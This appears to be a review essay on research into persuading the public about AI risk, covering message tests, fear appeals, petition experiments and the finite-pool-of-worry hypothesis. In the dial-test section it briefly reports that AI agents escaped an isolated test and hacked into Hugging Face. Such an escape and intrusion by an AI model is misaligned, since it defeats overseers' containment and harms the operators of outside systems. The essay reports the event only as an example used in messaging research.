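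Trippenbach and colleagues think the tendency to underestimate exponential growth stops people from seeing how quickly AI could advance once it helps to build its successors. They expect this bias to make scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a detailed account of runaway progress published in 2025, less persuasive because the later stages feel unrealistic. The bias is well established, but they cite no experiment showing that people worry more about AI once someone explains exponential growth to them.

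A 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities suggests that this is only part of the problem. The campaigner Noah Wilson cites it in *Effective AI Outreach*. In the survey, 67 percent of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, yet 72 percent worried about AI little or not at all. The bias may have affected when they expected trouble. Only 9 percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, compared with 22 percent within fifty.

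### Self-reference

Psychologists have known since 1977 that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which is called the self-reference effect. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this finding about memory to engagement with a political issue. They argue that an AI takeover remains abstract because nobody has lived through anything like one, while any parent can imagine losing a child.

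Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that nuclear war is an awkward case for their argument. In 1983, millions of Americans watched *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear war that had never happened, and it affected opinion. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that people can take an unprecedented catastrophe seriously if they have seen something like it on a smaller scale.

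Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested whether co-writing a story about an event can stand in for having experienced it. Participants entered details of their own lives, and an AI system used these to begin a story about them and suggest how it might continue. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about a 14-month wait for a medical appointment, caused by government cuts to funding for training specialists. In the other, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's daily life. The researchers compared the co-writers with people who read a ready-made story about the same topic, and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the differences, in standard deviations.

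| Topic | Closeness, against ready-made story | Closeness, against unrelated writing | Policy support, against ready-made story | Policy support, against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite cybersecurity | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

When people wrote stories about themselves, both risks felt closer by almost the same amount, but their policy views changed much more on satellites than on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues expected this difference because satellite security divides people less. They also changed the survey questions between the experiments, which may account for some of the gap. On science funding, the stories changed the policy views of people who knew little about the subject and had almost no effect on the rest.

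*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a climate experiment in which American parents read letters that appealed to family ties. The letters made parents more empathetic, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that they changed anyone's behaviour. A message can therefore feel personal without moving people to act, whether it is about a bereaved family or extinction.

### The availability heuristic

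Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. Journalists have reported many cases of deepfakes and chatbot-related suicides, but human extinction cannot have any past examples. The heuristic therefore predicts that people will overestimate the likelihood of the reported harms and underestimate that of extinction.

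Trippenbach and colleagues support this with data on internet searches. People in the United States and elsewhere hardly ever searched for "AI regulation" when the pause letter and the extinction statement were in the news in 2023. Searches rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine and similar deaths. The timing alone does not show that availability was the cause. People may have searched because the story upset them or because it was in the news, without changing their estimate of how often such deaths occur.

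People can also easily recall fictional AI catastrophes, such as the one in *The Terminator*. Trippenbach and colleagues fear that these make the danger look like entertainment. But in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, only 2.9 percent of the people who rejected the extinction statement dismissed it as science fiction. Far more thought other dangers were more important or that this one had not arrived yet.

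### Fear and the belief that something can be done

A fear appeal warns people that something terrible will happen unless they do what the message recommends. Public health campaigns have used fear appeals, and researchers have argued about them, for decades. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953. Frightened people may stop paying attention, become hostile towards the person frightening them, or forget and play down the threat.

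The communication scholar Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model to predict who will react defensively. In the model, people first judge how severe a threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it worries them, they then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. When they see both threat and efficacy as high, they try to control the danger by acting. When they see the threat as high but efficacy as low, they try to control their fear instead, for example by denying the problem or resenting the message.

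An extinction message may fail because signing a petition looks hopelessly small beside "everyone dies", the most severe threat possible. This worry is more specific than the idea that people cannot bear to think about death. Residents who oppose a data centre face a much smaller threat, but they know which council will vote on it and when. According to the model, a campaigner who warns of extinction should spend much of the message explaining how a treaty would work and why one phone call to a legislator could help bring it about.

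The evidence supports a mild version of the model. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a less frightening message or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect size was 0.29. Fear appeals worked better when they also told people that the recommended action was effective and that they could carry it out. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals generally backfired, so leaving out this reassurance seems to weaken a message without turning people against it.

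Individual messages can still backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. It also notes that fear seems to work better for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for habits. Fear may therefore be more useful to campaigners who want people to contact a legislator than to those who need volunteers to turn up every month.

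There is less evidence about actual behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions and made people more likely to seek information or talk to others. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found no effect. A meta-analysis cited in *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* found that fear appeals had positive effects on health behaviour in general. But health is an easier case than AI, because smokers can reduce their own risk by quitting, while someone who campaigns against superintelligence succeeds only if governments and companies on several continents change course.

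### Fear, hope and vivid stories about AI

The first experiments on AI warnings date from about 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, when most participants had heard far less about AI risk than people have now. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes one of them, Johanna Roniger's master's project at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

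The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. On a seven-point scale, it increased the share who called the risk from AI extremely high from 2 percent to 9 percent, and cut the share who called it extremely low to a third of the control group's figure. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, but the differences between the three were too small to be significant.

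Roniger's analysis of why the articles worked fits the research on efficacy. Readers who felt more fear were more supportive of regulation, but so were readers who thought regulation would work. The hopeful article was better at convincing readers that it would, and they also found that article more credible. Both the frightening and hopeful articles made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risk in the next six months. Because the study used only one article for each emotion, some other difference between the texts could explain the results. Roniger also tested a great many outcomes, and found it hard to make firm recommendations from this study alone.

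Another experiment from the same period compared stories about a single victim with statistics on the scale of the problem. In June 2023, the researchers used ChatGPT to draft short texts of both kinds for each of four dangers: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. They measured the concern of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia before and after reading. Every text increased concern, but the stories increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

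The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports. A campaigner can therefore make a future catastrophe vivid by describing one of its victims, without switching to a present harm. It is unclear whether this works for extinction, which would kill billions and leave no one to tell the story. The experiment also measured concern rather than action, so it is open to the same doubt as the letters to parents.

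In a pilot study from about 2025, Wilson gave 100 people one of four short texts. Here too, a story raised concern the most: a tale of humans gradually losing control of AI had more effect than expert opinion, an analogy or a technical argument, but the differences were not statistically significant. Wilson reported that 79 percent of readers became more concerned. This is weak evidence because the study had no control group, 20 of the participants were friends and relatives, and Wilson relied on asking people whether the text had changed their minds.

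### Arguments, with and without a reply

Written arguments seem much less persuasive when researchers ask people for a probability estimate before and after reading them. In September 2024 the research group AI Impacts published *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, about four informal polls of around 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

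In the first poll, a list of counterarguments followed each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, often after saying they found the argument fairly compelling, and only 7 raised them. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments for the main poll of 500 people. Twenty percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and the rest did not change theirs. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

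AI Impacts had included a dummy argument, which was presented as a threat to humanity but only predicted that AI would contribute a lot to music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It did poorly at raising their estimates of the risk, but two of the genuine arguments did worse. The worst was the argument that experts are worried, which is the one campaigners use most. One reader suggested that its example of a 5 percent chance of extinction may have lowered the estimates of participants who had started higher. The most successful arguments described familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people using dangerous tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a rival species did less well.

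These numbers depend partly on how people entered their answers. People changed their answers much more often when they used a slider than when they typed a figure, perhaps because they could not find the same spot twice. The polls are still a useful warning to campaigners who test their messages without counterarguments, because in public somebody will usually offer one.

A live discussion gives the speaker a chance to answer it. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, discussed objections raised by the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the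 event.

The audience arrived already worried. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies went largely unimpeded, was 40 to 60 percent at the start and 60 to 80 percent by the end. Most people kept their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Those who knew least about the subject changed the most, as in the experiment on science funding. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

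| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups started with similar estimates, so having more room to move does not explain why the newcomers' estimates shifted more. The result for experts is based on two people and may be due to chance. Objections did not have the effect they had in AI Impacts' first poll, possibly because Soares could respond to each one, whereas the poll's written counterarguments went unanswered.

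The event is weak evidence about the wider public. Only about half of the 180 people present completed both surveys, all of them had chosen to spend an evening on the topic, and some may have felt they should agree with the speaker. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a July 2023 poll with the same wording. The second survey also came at the end of the event, so nobody knows whether the newcomers were still as worried a week later.

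## What message tests find when present harms compete with extinction

Most of the experiments described so far measured the effect of a warning about catastrophe. Campaigners who must choose one message also need to know whether extinction works better or worse than jobs, children or data centres. Three organisations ran relevant tests between October 2025 and August 2026. Extinction came last in an American ranking and in a British trial, but American focus groups took catastrophe seriously once they heard about a real event.

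### Choosing among eighteen messages

The Seismic Foundation and Blue State surveyed 1,063 American adults online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to learn which themes would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative.

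Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. They like it because ratings are hard to compare. Many people give high marks to everything, and one person's six out of seven may mean the same as another's four. A forced choice avoids both problems, and with four messages, two clicks settle five of the six possible comparisons. Someone who picks message A as best and message D as worst has shown that they prefer A to the other three, and that they prefer both B and C to D.

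The respondents answered 15,945 questions between them. At four messages a question, that makes 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each message. In its simplest form, the method turns their picks into a score:

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

The counts in this table are invented to show how it works.

| Message | Times shown | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
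|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 3,540 | 1,300 | 590 | +0.20 |
| Mental health | 3,540 | 880 | 880 | 0 |
| Extinction | 3,540 | 600 | 1,310 | −0.20 |

A message that everyone picked as best whenever they saw it would score +1, and one that everyone picked as worst would score −1. Every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so scores average zero across the set. A negative score means only that a message did worse than its rivals, and a message could get one even if everyone who read it went on to sign a petition.

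Jobs had the highest average score. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that inflation and living costs had already made Americans nervous about work. The three messages about children also did very well and performed about equally. Weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest scores. Respondents were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk came last.

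In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in their breakdown it was last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, while those over 65 were the most engaged by jobs and children. Messages about children came second even among people who had none.

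Present harms did not always beat catastrophe. A warning that AI could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, which is also a catastrophe framing, did better than two themes about harms that people can already see. Perhaps respondents could picture a weapon more easily than the end of humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues think current worries about global security raised the warning's scores, which were highest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

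### What a ranking leaves out

Trippenbach and colleagues' test ranked messages against each other, so it cannot establish their conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". Suppose that a message about jobs would persuade 30 readers in 100 to sign a petition, and a message about extinction would persuade 28. Most respondents might still pick jobs when they saw the two together, and the scores could look the same if the true figures were 30 and 3. Reading about catastrophe on its own does seem to move people. In Wilson's small pilot, 80 percent said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation after reading for an average of three minutes. Roniger's frightening article had a similar effect in an experiment that, unlike Wilson's pilot, had a control group.

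A message's MaxDiff score also depends on which messages it is compared with. Each theme had three messages, so an extinction message appeared with at least one about jobs or children roughly three times in four. If Seismic had replaced those six messages with weaker ones, extinction would have scored higher without anyone changing their mind about it. Voters also encounter competing causes in everyday life, but they are seldom asked to compare four at once and name the worst.

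Wording matters as well. One of the three mental-health messages quoted someone whose AI therapist had left them unsure what was real. It did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme, while the other two averaged zero. The result for existential risk also rests on three sentences. Trippenbach and colleagues did vary the tactics, and found that the theme mattered more. For jobs and children, stating a risk plainly worked better than citing a consensus or telling a vivid story. Stories had done better in the 2023 experiment on victims and statistics, but these messages were single sentences, which leave little room for a story.

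The people who wrote the messages already expected extinction warnings to fail, and Trippenbach and colleagues present the survey as validation of that view. Writers who expect a message to fail can easily write a weak version of it without noticing, even if they have no obvious motive to rig the survey. These writers had none, because they want to prevent catastrophe and need to know what works. The test would be fairer if MIRI or ControlAI wrote the extinction messages and a teachers' union wrote the ones about jobs.

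Even the winning theme, jobs, had a weakness. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about work but rarely connected their own prospects with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this way might choose the jobs message every time, yet respond by taking an evening course rather than calling their representative.

### A randomised trial in Britain

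Social Change Lab designed its trial with a "mobilization gap" in mind. In a proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, its director wrote that most people worry about AI and want stronger regulation, yet few join campaigns or put pressure on politicians. The lab proposed to tell different groups about different harms, such as job losses, warfare, surveillance and existential risk, and then measure what people intended to do and whether they acted, for example by signing a petition.

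The trial, dated March 2026, involved 3,467 British adults and covered eleven harms. If a lab randomly assigns texts to readers, and those who read about water shortages end up more eager to act than those who read about extinction, the difference in texts is the most likely explanation. This kind of design doesn't rely on people to judge which message moves them most.

According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index of willingness to act. Job loss scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and extinction came last with 14. The tech founder who wrote the post was surprised that job loss did not score higher, since it is often the first AI harm people mention in surveys, and concluded that polls about what worries people are a poor guide to what will make them act.

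On these numbers, environmental harms are seven times as mobilising as extinction only if zero on the index means no effect, and the founder doesn't explain what zero means. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scaled the index to the highest-scoring harm. Suppose people rated their willingness to act from 1 to 7, and the index ran from 0 for an average rating of 3.40 to 100 for an average of 3.60. Extinction's 14 would then represent a rating of 3.43, less than a fifth of a point behind the environment. The order of the harms would be real, but the differences would be almost too small to matter to a campaigner.

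Signatures would be easier to interpret, but the founder gives only one figure for the whole sample. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of the participants, at least 867 people, had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This shows that many British adults will take at least a small action during a survey. The figure is not broken down by message, so readers cannot tell whether the people who read about extinction signed less often than the others, or how many would have signed without reading anything.

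Even a breakdown by harm might not show whether environmental harms draw more signatures than others. If the lab divided its participants equally, about 315 people read about each harm. With about a quarter of them signing, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to seven percentage points between two groups. The trial could therefore detect an effect if environmental harms doubled the number of signatures, but not if they increased it by a tenth.

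The lab also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were readier to act when a harm was happening now and when they were concerned for others, especially those they felt responsible for. These are correlations, because the lab could assign texts at random but not feelings. Someone who signs petitions every week may get angry about all eleven harms, and their anger would then partly reflect existing activism. In Roniger's experiment, fear was associated with support for regulation, but supporting a policy takes less effort than acting.

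People were not indifferent to extinction, despite its low score. Reading about AI in warfare raised their concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. This fits the American result for weapons of mass destruction, and the 2023 result in which a hypothetical victim of a nerve agent moved readers. Campaigners who want people to worry about the worst outcome may do better to describe one way it could happen than to start with the outcome itself.

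The American and British tests agree about extinction but not about jobs, which ranked first in one and did only moderately well in the other. The tests were run in different countries and asked different questions. Americans chose the message that struck them most, while British participants reported how willing they were to act after reading. Each test also left out one of the other's strongest themes. Seismic had no environmental theme, and the lab did not test the effect of AI companions on children, so neither shows how a message about data centres would compare with one about children.

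News can change the results too. Participants expressed much more anger about child safety in their written answers during the week when a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok peaked. A trial held a month earlier or later might have ranked some of the harms differently.

Social Change Lab had its own leanings. Its founder had worked extensively with the climate movement Extinction Rebellion, and its recent donors included the Climate Emergency Fund. In Waging Nonviolence, the lab had already urged the AI safety movement to "tie the local to the global". A sceptic may find it convenient that environmental harms came first in the trial. The lab registered its plans beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards but doesn't ensure that the text about extinction was as well written as the text about the environment.

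### Making catastrophe plausible

Campaigners can combine several harms. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to lead listeners from present harms to catastrophe within a single message. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down as their reaction changes, so researchers can see which sentences win them over or put them off. The research firm held two rounds, in late July and mid-August 2026, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

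Engagious expected that it would have to begin with the problems people already had. The script therefore opened with subjects such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It used the credibility gained there to introduce catastrophe, including people using AI to cause mass harm and AI becoming a threat by itself. It ended with six remedies:

- government tests of AI systems for dangerous abilities
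- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- tighter controls on chip exports
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- a stronger say for citizens over data centres

The July script failed at the step from present harms to catastrophe, where it relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. Engagious then rewrote the passage around a recent event in which AI agents from OpenAI escaped a supposedly isolated test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the August participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The risk of catastrophe, which had sounded like scaremongering in July, seemed plausible to them.

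The incident was not the only change between the rounds.

| Part of the script | July | August | Reaction in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to fear catastrophe | Warnings from company leaders | The Hugging Face incident | Much more persuasive |
| One of the present harms | AI makes people dumber | AI is dehumanising | Scored much better, especially with liberals |
| Resemblance to science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Openly acknowledged | People brought up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* |

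Any of these changes could have contributed, and Engagious had no control group that heard the August script without the incident. It does not report the number of participants or their dial scores, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Its preferred explanation is still believable because participants reacted so strongly to the story itself.

The tests offer less support for the idea that present harms must come first. Nobody heard a script that began with catastrophe, so Engagious could not compare the two orders. The July test also started with present harms to jobs and children, but that was evidently not enough for conservatives, who still found the catastrophe implausible. Starting with present harms might not even be necessary for an audience that hears about the incident straight away.

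In July, participants supported all six remedies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The British public also overwhelmingly preferred more active regulation in *UK Compass*, which draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults. A campaigner who wants tests and incident reports may therefore not need to persuade anyone that AI could kill them. ControlAI would still need to, because it wants a ban on superintelligence, which was not among the six remedies.

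Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and liked the specific measures more than the idea of "more regulation". Some of the conservative men feared that the United States would restrain itself while China did not, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the measures too, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government would enforce them competently.

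Engagious also played a script in favour of rapid AI development. Participants did not believe its promises of longer lives, plentiful food and economic growth, or its claim that AI would solve its own energy problem. But the firm was looking for a narrative supporting safety rules, and the industry would probably put more effort into its own case. A serious opponent would also dispute what the Hugging Face incident proves. Given the effect of counterarguments in AI Impacts' first poll, the August script still needs to be tested against a good reply.

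The incident also makes the earlier results dated. Seismic ran its survey nine months earlier, when advocates had no comparable event to cite in an extinction message. Repeating the survey with a message about the escaped agents would show whether the extinction theme is inherently weak or only lacked an example in October 2025.

### From approval to action

Both American tests relied on people's own judgments of what persuades them, which are often wrong, as AI Impacts' dummy argument about music showed. The British index avoids this problem because nobody had to compare the texts, but it relies on people's reports that they are willing to act, and they may never do so.

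Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured how far attitudes and actions can diverge. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. Some conversations were about a neutral subject, and the rest were meant to get participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

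The conversations increased the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

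Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was among the model's best strategies for changing attitudes but its worst for producing signatures, where it added 16.2 points. Prompting people to plan how they would act added 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the techniques added 23.7. A campaigner who chose a strategy by asking people for their opinions could therefore have picked the one that produced the fewest signatures.

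This is a reason for caution about attitude tests, but it doesn't make them worthless. With only fifteen versions, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and +0.5, and with eight strategies the range is wider still. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared ways of arguing for the same petitions, whereas Seismic and Social Change Lab compared different harms. The choice of harm may affect people's actions more than the choice of technique does.

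If it does not, campaigners may be arguing about the wrong thing. All eight strategies in the second experiment increased petition signing by 16.2 to 23.7 points, although their effects on attitudes varied about tenfold. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is getting people to engage at all. The results were also fairly consistent across the petitions. People signed even for nuclear disarmament, a subject as grim as AI catastrophe, when they had someone to discuss it with and a petition in front of them.

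The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who already did. This matters for AI because most people already favour regulation. If a message about jobs won over doubters while a message about extinction got existing supporters to act, the jobs message would do better in an attitude survey, but the extinction message would be better for a campaign that needed signatures quickly. Neither Seismic nor Engagious tested for this, and testing it in the British trial would require comparing signatures by harm and by earlier opinion.

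Petitions have their own limits as a measure, since a message that gets people to sign may not get them to vote or to volunteer for a year. Hackenburg and colleagues also paid their participants, as survey researchers usually do.

Climate researchers have tested messages on people who are not being paid to read them. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with Extinction Rebellion in Britain on a randomised trial involving more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities, to study how an activist group's language and imagery affect people's willingness to get involved locally. AI campaigners could run a similar trial with advertisements about data centres, children and extinction, all linked to the same petition.

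In the invented example comparing jobs with extinction, the better message to choose for preventing catastrophe changed when the extinction message moved 0.8 percent of its audience instead of 1 percent. To tell those two rates apart reliably, researchers would have to show each version to about 35,000 people, ten times as many as took part in the whole British trial.

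## Whether fear of extinction crowds out concern about present harms

The distraction claim is about how warnings of extinction affect other people's causes, whereas a message test can show whether such a warning helps the campaigner who uses it. Critics have made the claim since 2023, and they repeated it in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humanity might not exist in five years. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made matters worse. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) published *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* four days later.

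Critics rarely specify what the warnings crowd out. It could be any of four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| What extinction displaces | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern in one person's mind | Someone who reads about extinction stops caring about biased hiring software | Experiments that compare readers with non-readers |
| Space in the news | An editor runs a story about rogue AI instead of one about wrongful arrests | Counts of news coverage over time |
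| Legislators' time | A committee spends its only AI hearings on future models | Records of hearings and bills |
| Money | A foundation moves a grant from a civil rights group to a safety laboratory | Records of grants |

A committee's hours and a foundation's budget are plainly limited, at least in the short run. It is less obvious that worry is.

### The finite pool of worry

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so that more concern about one threat means less about another. The psychologist Elke Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, traced the idea to a 1991 paper by Linville and Fischer. She used it to caution climate campaigners that people frightened about global warming might worry less about some other serious risk.

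Weber's main evidence was an experiment with Argentine farmers. The farmers made the same decisions about crops in two scenarios, and in each they rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather, the cost of supplies and the price of crops. The second scenario added a seasonal forecast of bad growing conditions. With the forecast, the farmers worried more about the weather and less about politics, although nothing political had changed. Within each scenario, those who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the weather, with correlations of about −0.5.

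This fits the hypothesis, but all four worries concerned a single growing season. A farmer who expects terrible weather could sensibly conclude that taxes will matter less to this year's income, even if they are capable of worrying about both.

Weber also described a "single action bias": people who worry about a risk tend to take one step against it and then stop, even when further steps would help. Radiologists, for example, often stop searching an X-ray once they have found one abnormality. A voter who has signed a petition about extinction might feel that they have done enough about AI and ignore a later petition about facial recognition. That would be a kind of distraction even if the voter's concern about facial recognition never fell.

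The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a much larger test, because it gave almost everyone a new worry at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people rated climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average rating fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55 percent still called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, against 33 percent for Covid-19. But people talked about it less. The share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half.

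Weber then helped test the hypothesis in the United States, Italy and China. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as attention to Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry. In an early report on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), the team drew on about 20,000 survey responses and found that worry about climate change and terrorism increased with the number of Covid-19 cases. This supports the rival affect-generalization hypothesis, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes as the view that worry about one thing can amplify worry about others.

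*Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of links about climate change fell by 80 percent in the spring of 2020 and recovered only briefly, during that autumn's wildfires and droughts.

Worry about climate change did not hold up in every study. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which worry fell during the pandemic or armed conflicts. Evensen and colleagues note that earlier studies found a similar fall after the 2008 recession. They suggest that by 2020 climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's worries. Concern about AI is newer and probably less settled, so it may be easier to displace than the climate results imply.

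### What extinction headlines do to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi tested the idea on AI itself, in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before each experiment.

Each experiment had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One read about AI threatening humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as biased decisions, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects in similar prose.

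Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately about likelihood (whether the outcome would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). The third experiment used all three measures.

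The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one measured if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 registered hypotheses would pass that threshold by luck, so Hoes and Gilardi also calculated adjusted p-values, which are higher to account for the number of tests.

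| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
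| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Ratings of six of the seven present harms also rose, although only one of these increases remained significant after adjustment. If people had only a fixed amount of worry about AI, those ratings should have fallen.

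The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the impact of present harms, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment. It could be chance, or it could be a contrast effect, in which a biased hiring program seems less important to someone who has just read five headlines about the end of humanity. The third experiment had more participants, each of whom rated every statement instead of one per category, and it found no sign of such an effect. A real effect is therefore less likely but still possible, particularly among British readers, who took part only in the second experiment.

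In the third experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and more within AI's capability. They rated the two about equally on impact, perhaps because a ten-point scale doesn't have enough room to separate widespread job losses from the end of humanity.

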